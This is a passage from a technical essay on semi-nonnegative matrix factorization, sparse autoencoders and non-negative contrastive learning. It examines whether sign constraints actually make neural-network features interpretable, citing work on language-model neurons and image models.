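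The theorems also assume that the data are sums of parts, which is often false for photographs because objects in front hide those behind. Laurberg and colleagues simulated this with pictures of a man, a dog and the sun, combined in every possible way. They gradually reduced the brightness of the area where the man and the dog overlapped, from the sum of the two towards that of a single object. While the reduction was small, NMF recovered the three original pictures. Once it passed a certain size, NMF returned the man without the overlap, the dog without the overlap, and the overlap as a separate atom.

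## What changes when only the coefficients are non-negative

The uniqueness theorems for two non-negative factors apply only to data without negative numbers, but a network's activations usually include both positive and negative numbers. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, preprocessing that removes the negative entries may distort the structure of the activations. Most work in this area has therefore used semi-NMF, which requires non-negative coefficients but lets the data and the atoms have either sign.

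Papers that use semi-NMF often repeat the interpretability argument for NMF unchanged. In *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025) justify semi-NMF by citing Lee and Seung's work on parts, and write that it "retains this interpretability". But Lee and Seung's argument also needs non-negative atoms. A little algebra shows how much of the argument holds without them.

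### Semi-NMF as a relaxed form of clustering

Ding, Li and Jordan (2008) arrived at semi-NMF from clustering in *Convex and Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations*. In k-means, the atoms are cluster averages, and each data point has a coefficient of 1 for its own cluster and 0 for the others. If the data have both signs, the averages usually do too, but the coefficients are still non-negative. Allowing the coefficients to take any value from zero upwards gives semi-NMF.

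In semi-NMF, a coefficient therefore originally represented how strongly a data point belongs to a cluster, rather than how much of a part it contains. Ding and colleagues draw this distinction themselves, contrasting their link to clustering with Lee and Seung's "parts-of-whole" emphasis.

The algorithm alternates between updating the atoms W and the coefficients H. The atoms are unrestricted, so when the coefficients are fixed, ordinary least squares gives the best atoms directly as W = VHᵀ(HHᵀ)⁻¹. When the atoms are fixed, a multiplicative update much like NMF's adjusts the coefficients. As in NMF, the procedure guarantees only a local optimum.

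### Cancellation through opposed atoms

Once atoms can have negative entries, one atom can remove what another has added:

(1, 0) = 4/3 × (1, −0.5) + 2/3 × (−0.5, 1).

Both coefficients are positive, but the atoms still cancel in the second coordinate, where the first contributes −2/3 and the second contributes +2/3. This is the same cancellation problem that eigenfaces have.

The cancelling terms can also be very large. Gillis and Kumar (2014), in *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, consider the three data points (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, 1), with only two atoms available. The atoms (1, δ) and (−1, δ) fit the first two points with an error of δ each, and they fit the third exactly with two coefficients of 1/(2δ). With δ = 0.01, that means

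(0, 1) = 50 × (1, 0.01) + 50 × (−1, 0.01).

A smaller δ gives a better fit and larger coefficients. There is no best solution, because at δ = 0 the atoms are exact opposites and cannot produce the third point. Gillis and Kumar consider such cases unlikely in practice, but milder cancellation is easy to find.

It is already present in the example with which Ding and colleagues introduce semi-NMF. They factorize seven data points of five numbers each, using two atoms:

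(0.05, 0.40, 0.70, 0.30, −0.51) and (0.27, −0.40, −0.72, 0.08, 0.49).

The second, third and fifth entries of Semi-NMF's two atoms have opposite signs and nearly equal sizes. The cosine of the angle between the atoms is about −0.88, where −1 would mean they point in exactly opposite directions. All seven data points have positive coefficients for both atoms, so the atoms' contributions offset each other in those three of the five entries of every reconstruction. The averages of the two k-means clusters in the same data have a cosine of about −0.33, so the atoms are further apart in angle than the groups they were supposed to represent.

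In NMF, the atoms must lie in the non-negative orthant, which limits how wide their cone can be. Semi-NMF removes this constraint, so the cone can be wider and the atoms along its edges can point away from one another.

A wide cone also removes the zeros that NMF produces even without a sparsity penalty, because fewer data points lie on its surface or outside it. Ding and colleagues measured the share of nonzero coefficients in seven data sets, counting anything below a thousandth of the average as zero. With semi-NMF, 82 to 99.9 percent of the coefficients were nonzero, so the sign constraint alone did not make these codes sparse.

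### Zero has to mean absence

Suppose a feature measures the sentiment of a text, with coefficients from −3 for very negative texts to 3 for very positive ones. If b is the constant offset (the bias), a the atom and z the coefficient, then

x = b + z × a = (b − 3a) + (z + 3) × a.

The new offset is b − 3a and the new coefficient is z + 3, which runs from 0 to 6. The reconstruction is unchanged and no coefficient is negative, but a neutral text now contains three units of "positive sentiment", and only the most negative text contains none. The same shift works for any coefficient with a lower limit, and every coefficient has one over a finite collection. The original Semi-NMF has no offset, but an extra atom with a coefficient of 1 for every data point can act as one.

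The sign constraint is therefore meaningful only if something else fixes the zero point. Zero must be a common value, and items must take it when the concept is absent. Lee and Seung's data already met these requirements, since a black pixel has no light and a word absent from an article has a count of zero. Other quantities have no such value. Every sentence has a length, for example, so a zero coefficient for length could mark only some chosen minimum.

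Sparsity can determine the zero point when most texts lack the feature. If most texts are neutral, the original offset gives most of them a sentiment coefficient of zero, while the shifted offset gives them a coefficient of 3, which a sparsity penalty discourages. Without pressure towards zeros, the sign rule could not separate the neutral texts from the rest. This matters for SAEs because they learn their offset during training. Standard implementations also subtract the learned offset from the activation before computing the coefficients (Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues, 2026, *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*).

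Ding and colleagues tested how moving the origin affects semi-NMF. They took two data sets with both positive and negative entries and added the smallest constant that made every entry non-negative. On Wave, which has 5,000 items in two classes, the share of items that semi-NMF placed in the right class fell from 0.590 to 0.503. The same shift would not have affected PCA, which subtracts the mean first. They also report a fall from 0.729 to 0.647 on Ionosphere, which has 351 items, but their main table gives the unshifted accuracy as 0.595, not 0.729, so the Wave result is more reliable.

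### Rewriting a signed code with more atoms

A code with negative coefficients can always become a non-negative one without any shift. Split each coefficient z into its positive part z⁺ = max(z, 0) and its negative part z⁻ = max(−z, 0), so that z = z⁺ − z⁻. Then

z × a = z⁺ × a + z⁻ × (−a).

Negating an atom makes its negative coefficient positive, so 2a − 3b becomes 2a + 3(−b). Gillis and Kumar apply this to a whole matrix and note that it needs at most twice as many atoms. An atom needs a negated copy only if its coefficients take both signs.

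Splitting a coefficient changes neither the reconstruction nor the usual measures of sparsity. At most one of z⁺ and z⁻ is nonzero, so a data point that used 30 atoms still uses 30, and the sum of the absolute coefficients stays the same. The only drawback is a larger dictionary. Subtracting one coefficient from the other merges an antipodal pair into one signed atom.

Signed and non-negative codes can describe the same data, so the disagreement about negative coefficients is about how to group features. Wieciech and colleagues give the example of "pressure too high" and "pressure too low". A signed code can treat these as two ends of one feature, while a non-negative code lists them as two features with nothing connecting them. Separate features are easier to label one at a time, but a single signed feature records that the two conditions are opposites, and we can't tell from the algebra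 which helps a reader more.

Wieciech and colleagues calculate that if a fraction p of the features come in exactly opposite pairs, a signed dictionary needs only 1 − p/2 times as many atoms. For 10,000 features, with one in five belonging to a pair, it would need 9,000 atoms. This reduction is the main practical argument for signed sparse autoencoders.

Two separate atoms with non-negative coefficients don't have to point in exactly opposite directions. If a model stores "hot" and "cold" 150 degrees apart, two such atoms can match both directions, while a single signed atom can match at most one of them exactly.

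### Covering a space with one extra atom

Doubling the dictionary is more than the constraint requires. Gillis and Kumar prove that one additional atom is always enough. Take the two ordinary axes of the plane and add a third atom equal to minus their sum:

a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1), c = (−1, −1).

Since a + b + c = 0, adding the same amount to all three coefficients does not change the result. We can therefore make a signed code non-negative by giving c a coefficient of zero, then raising all three coefficients equally until none is negative.

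| Point | Coefficients of a and b | Non-negative coefficients of a, b and c |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2, 1 | 2, 1, 0 |
| (−1, 0) | −1, 0 | 0, 1, 1 |
| (0, −2) | 0, −2 | 2, 0, 2 |
| (−2, 1) | −2, 1 | 0, 3, 2 |

Three atoms therefore cover the whole plane, and the same construction covers a space of d dimensions with d + 1 atoms, which is the fewest possible. If d atoms are linearly independent, each point has exactly one code, and the point equal to minus their sum has a coefficient of −1 for every atom. If they are linearly dependent, they do not span the space even with negative coefficients.

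The dictionary {a, b, c} contains no antipodal pair, but it still represents opposites, since −a = b + c. A person looking through the atoms would find nothing labelled "minus a", and the point (−1, 0) would appear to consist of two unrelated things. The choice of atoms is also arbitrary. Rotating all three by the same angle gives another dictionary that covers the plane just as well, so the sign constraint cannot single out one dictionary. Circular features, such as the ring on which some language models place the days of the week, are similarly ambiguous, because three, four or seven atoms could all cover the ring.

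Gillis and Kumar's theorem implies that, for real data, the error of the best semi-NMF with r atoms is no larger than that of the best unconstrained factorization with r − 1 atoms. A dictionary of 100 atoms with non-negative coefficients can therefore fit the data at least as well as an unconstrained dictionary of 99 atoms.

Requiring only the coefficients to be non-negative often doesn't increase the number of atoms needed. An exact factorization needs no extra atom if all the nonzero data points lie strictly on one side of a flat surface through the origin, as non-negative data always do. For approximate factorizations, the same condition applies to the best unconstrained approximation, which the singular value decomposition (SVD) provides.

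Ding and colleagues give an example in which the residual is 0.27940 for the SVD and 0.27944 for semi-NMF, and conclude that semi-NMF's "enhanced interpretability" does not reduce accuracy. The coefficients that the SVD gives to their seven data points all lie on one side of a line through the origin, so by the theorem some semi-NMF must have the same error as the SVD. The residuals are so close because the non-negativity constraint ruled out almost nothing in this example.

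Gillis and Kumar question whether semi-NMF of non-negative data makes sense, because a simple transformation of the SVD usually solves the problem. In their tests, the transformation matched the unconstrained error on 500 random non-negative matrices with 20 atoms and another 500 with 80. It usually did not match it on matrices of pure Gaussian noise, whose columns surround the origin. The transformed coefficients typically contain only one zero per atom across the whole data set, so they are far from sparse.

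One suggestion is to add structure, such as requiring the coefficients to be sparse. Some papers that use semi-NMF already do this. *DUNE* (2026) applies semi-NMF to a layer whose activations are non-negative and adds a penalty on the total size of the coefficients. *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models* (2024) uses the same kind of penalty with signed activations, because only a few concepts are expected to be present in any one sample.

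### Assumptions that make the atoms unique

Requiring only the coefficients to be non-negative leaves many possible dictionaries, so finding a unique one takes an added assumption. Three common assumptions are sparsity, minimum volume and atoms that stay near the data.

The effect of sparsity is clearest in the extreme case where each data point may use only one atom. Suppose every data point is a positive multiple of (1, 0), (0, 1) or (−1, −1). The three atoms must then point in those directions, since a rotated dictionary would need two atoms for most points.

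Real codes use many atoms at once, so sparsity determines the dictionary only if the data contain enough different combinations of atoms. SAEs combine sparsity with non-negative coefficients, but Wieciech and colleagues point to evidence that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starts can learn substantially different features. The researchers treat SAE dictionaries as useful decompositions, without claiming that there is one true set of atoms.

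For example, with three atoms in a plane and coefficients that sum to one, the data lie inside a triangle whose corners are the atoms. The minimum-volume method chooses the smallest triangle that contains the data. If the data include the corners, any other triangle that contains the data must also contain the original one, so the smallest triangle is unique. When no data points lie exactly at the corners, the sufficiently scattered condition guarantees this uniqueness instead. Minimum volume is the best supported of the three assumptions for signed activations because it does not restrict the signs of the atoms.

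Requiring the coefficients to sum to one also removes the dependence on the origin. Moving every data point by a vector t moves every atom by t and leaves the coefficients unchanged, because Σ hᵢ(wᵢ + t) = Σ hᵢwᵢ + t. But the coefficients become shares of a whole, so one can rise only if another falls. This suits a satellite pixel that is 60 percent forest and 40 percent water, but it suits a sentence less well, because a sentence can express anger and politeness strongly at the same time.

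The third assumption is that atoms are built from data points, which keeps them near the data. Ding and colleagues call their version convex-NMF and write it as V ≈ VGH, where G and H are non-negative and each atom, a column of VG, is a weighted average of data points. Archetypal analysis also requires each data point to be a weighted average of the atoms.

Requiring the atoms to be non-negative combinations of data points can give a unique answer because two cones must then coincide. The atoms lie inside the cone of the data, and an exact fit requires the data to lie inside the cone of the atoms. If the data's cone has a tip and exactly r edges, the r atoms must lie along those edges, one on each. For the two pictures (2, 1) and (1, 2), NMF allows infinitely many pairs of atoms, but this rule leaves only the pictures themselves. When the data surround the origin, their cone is the whole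 space and has no edges. Archetypal analysis still works in that case because it uses the corners of the data cloud, although one extreme outlier can then become an atom.

Ding and colleagues compared semi-NMF with convex-NMF on the two data sets that have both signs:

| | Ionosphere | Wave |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering accuracy, k-means | 0.422 | 0.502 |
| Clustering accuracy, semi-NMF | 0.595 | 0.590 |
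| Clustering accuracy, convex-NMF | 0.547 | 0.574 |
| Nonzero coefficients, semi-NMF | 82% | 97% |
| Nonzero coefficients, convex-NMF | 50% | 49% |

Semi-NMF and convex-NMF both require non-negative coefficients and use the same kind of multiplicative update, so the difference in sparsity comes from the rule for the atoms. In the example with seven data points, convex-NMF also reduced the cancellation. The cosine between its two atoms is about −0.23, compared with −0.88 for semi-NMF, and 4 of its 14 coefficients are zero. Its residual is higher, at 0.309 compared with 0.279 for semi-NMF.

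Ding and colleagues call the convex atoms more interpretable because these atoms lie closer to the cluster averages, at a distance of 0.08 compared with 0.53 for semi-NMF. That is a reasonable standard for clustering, but they did not ask anyone to interpret the atoms. Their experiments do show that two methods can return very different atoms even when both require non-negative coefficients.

### Semi-NMF on the neurons of language models

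Shafran and colleagues give semi-NMF its most detailed test on language models, applying it to the MLP layers, the part of each block that processes every token separately. An MLP layer computes many neuron activations and adds up one output vector per neuron, weighted by that neuron's activation. A single neuron often takes part in several concepts, so Shafran and colleagues look for groups of neurons that are active together.

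The method factorizes a matrix of activations, with one column per token, into atoms whose entries can be positive or negative and coefficients that are non-negative. Each atom is a weighted group of neurons. During training, the method keeps only the largest 1 percent of each atom's entries by absolute value (5 percent for the small model GPT-2) and sets the rest to zero. This makes the atoms sparse, whereas an SAE's sparsity penalty acts on the coefficients.

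The training data were 200 sentences written by GPT-4o-mini, 10 for each of 20 concepts. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2 Small, and the dictionaries had 100 to 400 atoms.

Their first test measures whether a feature responds to the concept in its description. GPT-4o-mini wrote a description from the inputs with the largest coefficients, and the researchers then generated five sentences that fit it and five neutral ones. For each sentence, they took the highest cosine similarity between the atom and any token's activation. The score is the logarithm of the average for the concept sentences divided by the average for the neutral ones, so a score above zero means the atom matches the concept sentences better.

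More than 75 percent of the semi-NMF features scored above zero. In Llama, the average was 2.99 in the first layer, 0.81 in layer 12 and 0.48 in the last. These scores were comparable to or better than those of large public SAEs trained on the outputs of MLP layers, and better than those of SAEs with 100 latents trained on the same 200 sentences. The small SAEs were hard to train on so little data, and tended to have latents that were active too often or never. The researchers trained 252 of them and evaluated 2,520 checkpoints to find reasonable ones. That was a fair effort, but the need for such a large search also suggests that the setting was a poor fit for SAEs.

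The second test is steering. The researchers gave a model the words "I think that", amplified one feature and let the model continue. GPT-4o-mini gave each continuation two ratings from 0 to 2, one for how well it expressed the feature's concept and one for fluency. The final score is their harmonic mean. For each feature, the researchers tried seven strengths with both signs, generated eight samples for each combination (112 continuations in all), and kept the best result. On a sample of 50 ratings, GPT-4o-mini's judgements correlated with human judgements at 0.8.

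Semi-NMF beat both kinds of SAE in every layer tested. It also often matched or beat difference-in-means, a supervised method that subtracts the average activation on neutral sentences from the average on sentences about a concept. The absolute scores were modest. In Llama, semi-NMF's average combined score, out of a maximum of 2, was 0.10 in the first layer and peaked at 0.45 in layer 23.

None of these comparisons varies the sign constraint. The SAEs also have non-negative coefficients, so the constraint cannot explain why semi-NMF outperformed them. Difference-in-means produces one direction, without coefficients. Shafran and colleagues left out PCA and ICA, which allow negative coefficients, because earlier work had found them weaker than SAEs at steering. PCA also differs from semi-NMF in several ways besides the sign constraint. Isolating the constraint's effect would require comparing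 semi-NMF with a version that allows signed coefficients but has the same number of equally sparse atoms.

The tests also evaluate the atoms more than the coefficients. The detection score uses cosine similarity, which can be negative. The steering test tries both f and −f because some features may suppress a concept instead of promoting it. In later layers, the descriptions came from the tokens that a feature raises most and those it lowers most. The non-negative coefficients helped to find the atoms and choose the example sentences, but the evaluation considers both the positive and negative directions of each atom.

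Shafran and colleagues did vary the sparsity of the atoms. In Llama, keeping 1 percent of the entries gave the best steering score in all five layers tested, though only narrowly. In layer 23, for example, the score was 0.45 at 1 percent, 0.41 at 5 percent and 0.34 at 10 percent. For detection, their averages were best at 10 percent in four of the six layers, although they describe 1 percent as optimal there too. They also compared three ways of starting the algorithm and found similar average scores, but this does not show that the three starts found the same atoms, which uniqueness would require.

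Their analysis of the days of the week shows how a feature with a positive coefficient can work by lowering the scores a model gives to other possible next words. The features for the seven days share a core of neurons, and each also has neurons of its own. In GPT-2 Large, amplifying the core raised the scores of all seven day names by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying the neurons exclusive to Tuesday raised the score of "Tuesday" by only 0.5 and lowered those of the other six days by 2.2 to 3.3, so these neurons select Tuesday mainly by suppressing the other days.

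Shafran and colleagues correctly describe the layer as combining groups of neurons additively, but the output vectors being added have entries of both signs, so one group can cancel the effect of another. Banning negative entries from the atoms would not prevent this, because the cancellation can happen after the neurons, in their output to the rest of the network.

The study's dictionaries had fewer than 500 atoms, while public SAEs have many thousands, and Shafran and colleagues leave larger dictionaries to future work. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes semi-NMF as competitive with SAEs in small evaluations, but notes that systematic large comparisons are still limited. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) applies the same factorization in practice, using it to find the neurons behind a concept and then editing the model's weights to erase its knowledge of that concept.

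## Experiments that add or remove the sign constraint in image models

Unlike Shafran and colleagues, some image researchers have trained the same kind of model with and without the sign constraint. However, several of their experiments also changed the model's sparsity, width or training penalties.

### Faces in which plain NMF finds no parts

Lee and Seung's success with faces depended partly on which photographs they used. The ORL images, another standard set, include ten pictures of each of 40 people, with varying lighting and expressions. Li, Hou and colleagues (2001), in *Learning Spatially Localized, Parts-Based Representation*, found that NMF's atoms for these images covered the whole face. Patrik Hoyer repeated the experiment in *Non-negative matrix factorization with sparseness constraints* and got the same result. The usual explanation is that the ORL faces are less well aligned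 than those in Lee and Seung's photographs. *ORL Images*, a worked example from the Nimfa software library, also reports whole-face atoms in a dictionary of 25.

Atoms and coefficients were non-negative in all of these runs, so the two constraints together do not guarantee parts. Li and colleagues responded by adding a term to the objective that favours localized atoms. Hoyer instead let the user set the sparseness of each atom, or of each atom's coefficients, directly. For a list x of n numbers, he defines

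sparseness(x) = (√n − Σ|xᵢ| / √(Σxᵢ²)) / (√n − 1).

The result is 1 if only one number is nonzero, and 0 if all the numbers have the same size. For (3, 0, 0, 4), the sizes add up to 7 and the length is √(9 + 16) = 5, so the sparseness is (2 − 7/5) / (2 − 1) = 0.6. The list (3, 0, 0, −4) also scores 0.6, because signs don't affect the measure. In a large image whose lit pixels are all equally bright, a sparseness of 0.5 means about a quarter of the pixels are lit, and 0.75 means about 6 percent are.

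Hoyer set the sparseness of the ORL atoms to 0.5, 0.6 and 0.75. As sparseness increased, the atoms changed from whole faces to local features. On the face images that Lee and Seung had used, setting the atoms' sparseness to 0.8 produced parts much like those of plain NMF, but at 0.2 the parts disappeared. They also disappeared when he set the coefficients' sparseness to 0.8 and left the atoms' sparseness unconstrained. Each face could then use only a few atoms, so each atom had to account for more of the face, and the dictionary resembled the whole-face prototypes of vector quantization.

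Hoyer applied NMF to small patches of natural scenes, splitting their contrast into a positive and a negative channel to make the data non-negative. Plain NMF learned round blobs. When he set the sparseness of the coefficients to 0.85 and left the sparseness of the atoms unconstrained, it learned edges and lines at various angles, which many researchers consider the best low-level features for natural images.

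All of these runs obey the same sign rules, so the sparseness settings explain the differences between them. This is good evidence for the joint reading of the claim, although which factor needs to be sparse varies with the data. The runs don't show whether the sign rules matter once the sparseness is fixed. Hoyer notes that his method could easily handle signed numbers by setting the signs aside, adjusting the sizes and then restoring the signs. He could have run a signed factorization with equally sparse atoms, but the paper does not report one.

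### Autoencoders with non-negative weights

A researcher can restrict the signs of an autoencoder's activations (the coefficients) or of its weights (which include the atoms). Early work on "non-negative" autoencoders mainly concerns the weights. Hosseini-Asl, Zurada and Nasraoui (2016), in *Deep Learning of Part-based Representation of Data Using Sparse Autoencoders with Nonnegativity Constraints*, describe two predecessors. Lemme and colleagues built a non-negative sparse autoencoder (NNSAE) that uses the same weights for encoding and decoding. Chorowski and Zurada trained a classifier with non-negative weights and found recognizable pieces of handwritten digits in it, though the constraint made it slightly less accurate.

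Hosseini-Asl and colleagues designed a network, the NCAE, that discourages negative weights without forbidding them. Each negative weight w adds (α/2)w² to the training loss, while positive weights add nothing. They compared it with an ordinary sparse autoencoder in which every weight, positive or negative, adds (λ/2)w². Both α and λ were 0.003, and the networks shared a penalty that pushes each unit's average activation towards 0.05.

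Both networks also use a sigmoid function, which keeps every activation between 0 and 1. The coefficients are therefore non-negative in both, so the comparison tests the sign of the weights instead. It is partly confounded because the NCAE's positive weights can grow freely, while those of the ordinary network cannot. That freedom alone might improve the NCAE's reconstruction.

| Reconstruction error on test images | Handwritten digits (196 atoms) | ORL faces (300 atoms) |
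|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sparse autoencoder | 7.50 | 8.64 |
| NNSAE | 4.38 | 15.74 |
| NMF | 2.81 | 7.57 |
| NCAE | 1.88 | 5.49 |

On the ORL faces, the ordinary autoencoder learned blends of whole faces. The NCAE's features showed eyes, noses and mouths, often several in one feature, and raising α from 0.003 to 0.3 made the pieces smaller. But NMF and the NNSAE, whose atoms contain no negative numbers, still gave mostly whole faces. Hosseini-Asl and colleagues attribute this to the strictness of the constraint in those two methods. A simpler explanation for NMF, which fits Hoyer's results, is that it had no sparsity penalty.

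The NCAE's units were also less active than the ordinary autoencoder's, despite the identical sparsity penalty, and its weights were sparser. On the digits, Hosseini-Asl and colleagues describe the NCAE's features as strokes and dots. They call the features of NMF and the NNSAE even more local but harder to recognize as parts of digits. Those features resemble the strokes that shrank to single pixels in Lee and Seung's conic code.

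Hosseini-Asl and colleagues also stacked the autoencoders into classifiers. On the digits, the NCAE version reached 84.8 percent accuracy before the final round of training, compared with 52.8 percent for the ordinary version. After that round, the gap narrowed to 97.9 versus 97.3 percent. These scores measure how useful the features are to a classifier. The evidence that people can understand the features comes from the researchers' own inspection of the images.

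### Why ordinary contrastive features have no meaningful axes

Contrastive learning trains a network on images without labels. The network turns each image x into a list of numbers f(x), its features. Two altered copies of one photograph, for example with different crops or colours, form a positive pair and should get similar features. Copies of different photographs form negative pairs and should get dissimilar ones. The usual loss for an image x with a positive partner x⁺ and negative partners xᵢ⁻ is

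−log [ exp(f(x) · f(x⁺)) / (exp(f(x) · f(x⁺)) + Σ exp(f(x) · f(xᵢ⁻))) ].

The features enter this loss only through dot products, and a rotation R leaves every dot product unchanged:

Rf(x) · Rf(x′) = f(x)ᵀRᵀRf(x′) = f(x) · f(x′).

Suppose a cat has the features (1, 0) and a plane has (0, 1). Rotating both by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). The second feature now responds equally to cats and planes, but the dot product is still zero and the loss is the same, so training does not favor the readable version. The matrix Q gave a signed factorization the same freedom, except that here Q must be a rotation or a reflection.

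*Non-negative Contrastive Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) removes most of this freedom by applying ReLU to the network's final output. The method, NCL, otherwise keeps the training settings of SimCLR, a standard contrastive method. The 45-degree rotation is no longer possible because it would make one of the plane's features negative.

ReLU also encourages zeros. In a signed network, the feature vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a dot product of zero because the products 1 and −1 cancel. Products of non-negative features cannot cancel, so the dot product of two images is zero only if they share no active feature. Since training pushes negative pairs apart, each image ends up with few active features. Wang and colleagues found that about 90 percent of NCL's features were zero for a given image, while the ordinary network had almost no zeros.

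Wang and colleagues prove that NCL with a related loss is a form of NMF. The matrix has one row and one column for every possible altered image, and each entry is how often two altered images come from the same photograph, adjusted for how common each one is. The factorization is FFᵀ, where each row of F contains one altered image's features, scaled by how common that image is. Because both factors use F, one ReLU makes them both non-negative, so NCL avoids the weakness of semi-NMF. But NCL never reconstructs an image from its features, so a feature need not correspond to a part of the image.

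### The uniqueness theorem and its assumptions

Wang and colleagues assume that images belong to hidden classes, which need not match any labels. Their uniqueness theorem requires the following:

- The two images of a positive pair are independent draws from the same hidden class.
- Each hidden class has at least one image that belongs to it alone.
- The network has as many features as there are hidden classes.

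The loss then has only one solution, apart from the order of the features. Feature j of an image x equals P(cⱼ | x) / √P(cⱼ), the probability that x belongs to class cⱼ divided by the square root of the class's overall probability.

The proof follows the argument for separable factorizations. Any other solution must equal the original features multiplied by a matrix T that rotates or reflects them. Each image that belongs to a single class has only one positive feature, and together these images require every row of T to be non-negative. T can then only reorder the features, as in Plumbley's theorem.

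Wang and colleagues checked the requirement for unambiguous images on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. About 70 percent of the images had fewer than 20 active features. The 16 sparsest images each had two, so no image met the requirement exactly, although they consider it approximately met.

The hidden classes are also harder to equate with human concepts than the word "class" suggests. Each positive pair consists of two altered copies of one photograph, which usually share much more than a category. Wang and colleagues respond that hidden classes can be much finer than labels, such as a specific type of car, and that in the extreme each photograph can be its own class. In that extreme case, the independence assumption is easy to accept, but the theorem requires one feature per photograph, and a person would learn little from such a dictionary.

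They also trained a version in which positive pairs were different photographs with the same CIFAR-10 label. NCL then concentrated its activity in about ten features, as the theorem predicts. The concepts came from the labels, and non-negativity aligned the features with them.

### Class consistency and disentanglement

Wang and colleagues mainly measure interpretability by class consistency. For each feature, they take all the images on which it is active and calculate the share that belongs to the most common class. A feature active on 80 images of cats and 20 of dogs scores 80 percent. NCL scored much higher than ordinary contrastive learning (CL).

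In *Bayesian Gated Non-Negative Contrastive Learning*, Cui, Zhang and Hu (2026) repeated the comparison with a similar measure and added two more non-negative methods. One keeps only the largest NCL features of each image. The other, their own BayesNCL, learns a gate that switches features on or off for each image.

| Semantic consistency | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CL | 10.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
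| NCL | 53.82 | 9.91 | 14.93 |
| NCL, largest features only | 51.81 | 12.32 | 14.27 |
| BayesNCL | 56.50 | 22.02 | 36.14 |

Class consistency gives any code without zeros the same scores that CL received. If a feature is active on every image, the most common class makes up 10 percent of the active images in CIFAR-10 and 1 percent in the other two sets. A signed feature in CIFAR-10 could be strongly positive for cats and close to zero for everything else and still score 10 percent. We therefore can't tell from this measure whether NCL scored higher because its values are non-negative or because some of them are zero.

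Wang and colleagues' picture grids are a fairer comparison because they show the images with the largest values for each feature, so they don't depend on zeros. With CL, a single feature's top images include both deer and planes, while with NCL they mostly come from one class. The grids for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100 show the same contrast.

Their measure of disentanglement, SEPIN, estimates how much information a feature carries about the image that the other features don't. They ranked the features of each network by this quantity and averaged it over the top ones. These are the results for ImageNet-100, multiplied by 100:

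| | Top feature | Top 10 | Top 100 | All features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CL | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| NCL | 7.43 | 5.93 | 3.87 | 0.48 |

NCL's best features are far more distinct from one another, but the average over all 2,048 is almost the same. Wang and colleagues attribute the similar averages to noisy features. They also tested on an artificial set of simple shapes whose true factors are known. The mutual information gap, which is 1 when a single feature captures each factor and 0 when several do so equally well, rose from 0.037 to 0.065, still close to the bottom of the scale.

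Deleting features gives the clearest evidence that NCL's axes matter. Wang and colleagues used the features of ImageNet-100 images to search for other images of the same class. When they kept a random quarter of the features, NCL's retrieval score fell from 14.2 to 8.2, while CL's fell from 10.9 to 10.0. When they kept the quarter with the highest average activation, NCL's score stayed at 14.2. NCL's information is concentrated in some of the axes, while CL's is spread over all of them, as the rotation argument predicts.

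With the constraint, the accuracy of a simple classifier trained on the network's internal representation rose from 87.6 to 87.8 percent on CIFAR-10, from 58.6 to 59.7 percent on CIFAR-100 and from 68.7 to 69.4 percent on ImageNet-100. That representation comes from an earlier layer than the non-negative features, so these figures measure a side effect of the constraint on the rest of the network.

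### Attempts to separate signs from zeros

Like non-negativity, a penalty on the total size of the features stops them from rotating. Rotating (1, 0) by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71), which raises the total size from 1 to 1.42. A signed but sparse network might therefore have readable axes too.

Wang and colleagues trained such a network on CIFAR-10, and only 0.03 percent of its features were zero, compared with 69.65 percent for NCL with the same loss. Its accuracy was 87.2 percent, against 88.0 without the penalty and 88.6 for NCL. In this setting, ReLU was more effective than the penalty at producing zeros. The experiment doesn't compare signed and non-negative features at equal sparsity, and Wang and colleagues don't report the class consistency of the penalized network.

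The opposite test would keep the features positive but remove the zeros. Wang and colleagues mention functions that would do this, such as the sigmoid, but chose ReLU because it produces sparser features. They do not report how readable the strictly positive features were.

Cui and colleagues found that consistency scores can differ widely between non-negative methods. On ImageNet-100, BayesNCL scored 36.14, compared with 14.93 for another non-negative method. Making features sparser by keeping only the largest ones raised the score on CIFAR-100 but slightly lowered it on the other two datasets. Replacing BayesNCL's on-off gate, which sets some features to exactly zero, with one that only shrinks them reduced the score from 22.02 to 8.54 on CIFAR-100, but only from 36.14 to 33.15 on ImageNet-100.

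At the end of NCL's training on CIFAR-100, the rank correlation between a feature's class consistency and how often it was active was −0.91. Features that were rarely active had much higher scores. Part of this follows from the definition of class consistency, since a feature active on a single image scores 100 percent. Sparse codes therefore have an advantage over dense ones whenever the two are compared on this measure.

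In *Sparse CLIP*, a larger study, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) tested the sign constraint in CLIP, a contrastive model that learns to match images with captions. They trained small versions on 15 million image-caption pairs, with and without ReLU, at several widths. Without ReLU, every feature stayed active and extra width did not improve accuracy. With ReLU, wider models were sparser and more accurate, but at the original width ReLU reduced accuracy. The effect of the constraint therefore depends on how many features the model has, and Qin and colleagues conclude that non-negativity alone is not enough for a satisfactory dictionary.

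Another experiment compared ReLU with two other methods, a size penalty and a rule that keeps the 512 largest features. ReLU gave the best accuracy, but the other two methods cut the number of active features sharply from the start of training, so sparsity again differed. All of these small experiments recorded accuracy and the number of active features, but none measured readability.

Qin and colleagues measured Clarity in their full-size models, which have 55,296 features. Clarity is the average similarity between the images that activate a feature, measured with the original CLIP model. On ImageNet, a model with 0.66 percent of its features active scored 0.549, and one with 0.47 percent active scored 0.559. The average similarity across the whole data set was 0.485, and two public sparse autoencoders scored 0.519 and 0.521. Sparse autoencoders normally have the same sign constraint, so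 these scores don't show whether the constraint affects Clarity. The dense version of the model would have been the natural comparison, but it has no Clarity score.

### What class labels can show about understanding

Class labels are useful evidence because people created the categories, and a person could probably name a feature that responds only to cats. Labels also let researchers score thousands of features without asking people to judge them.

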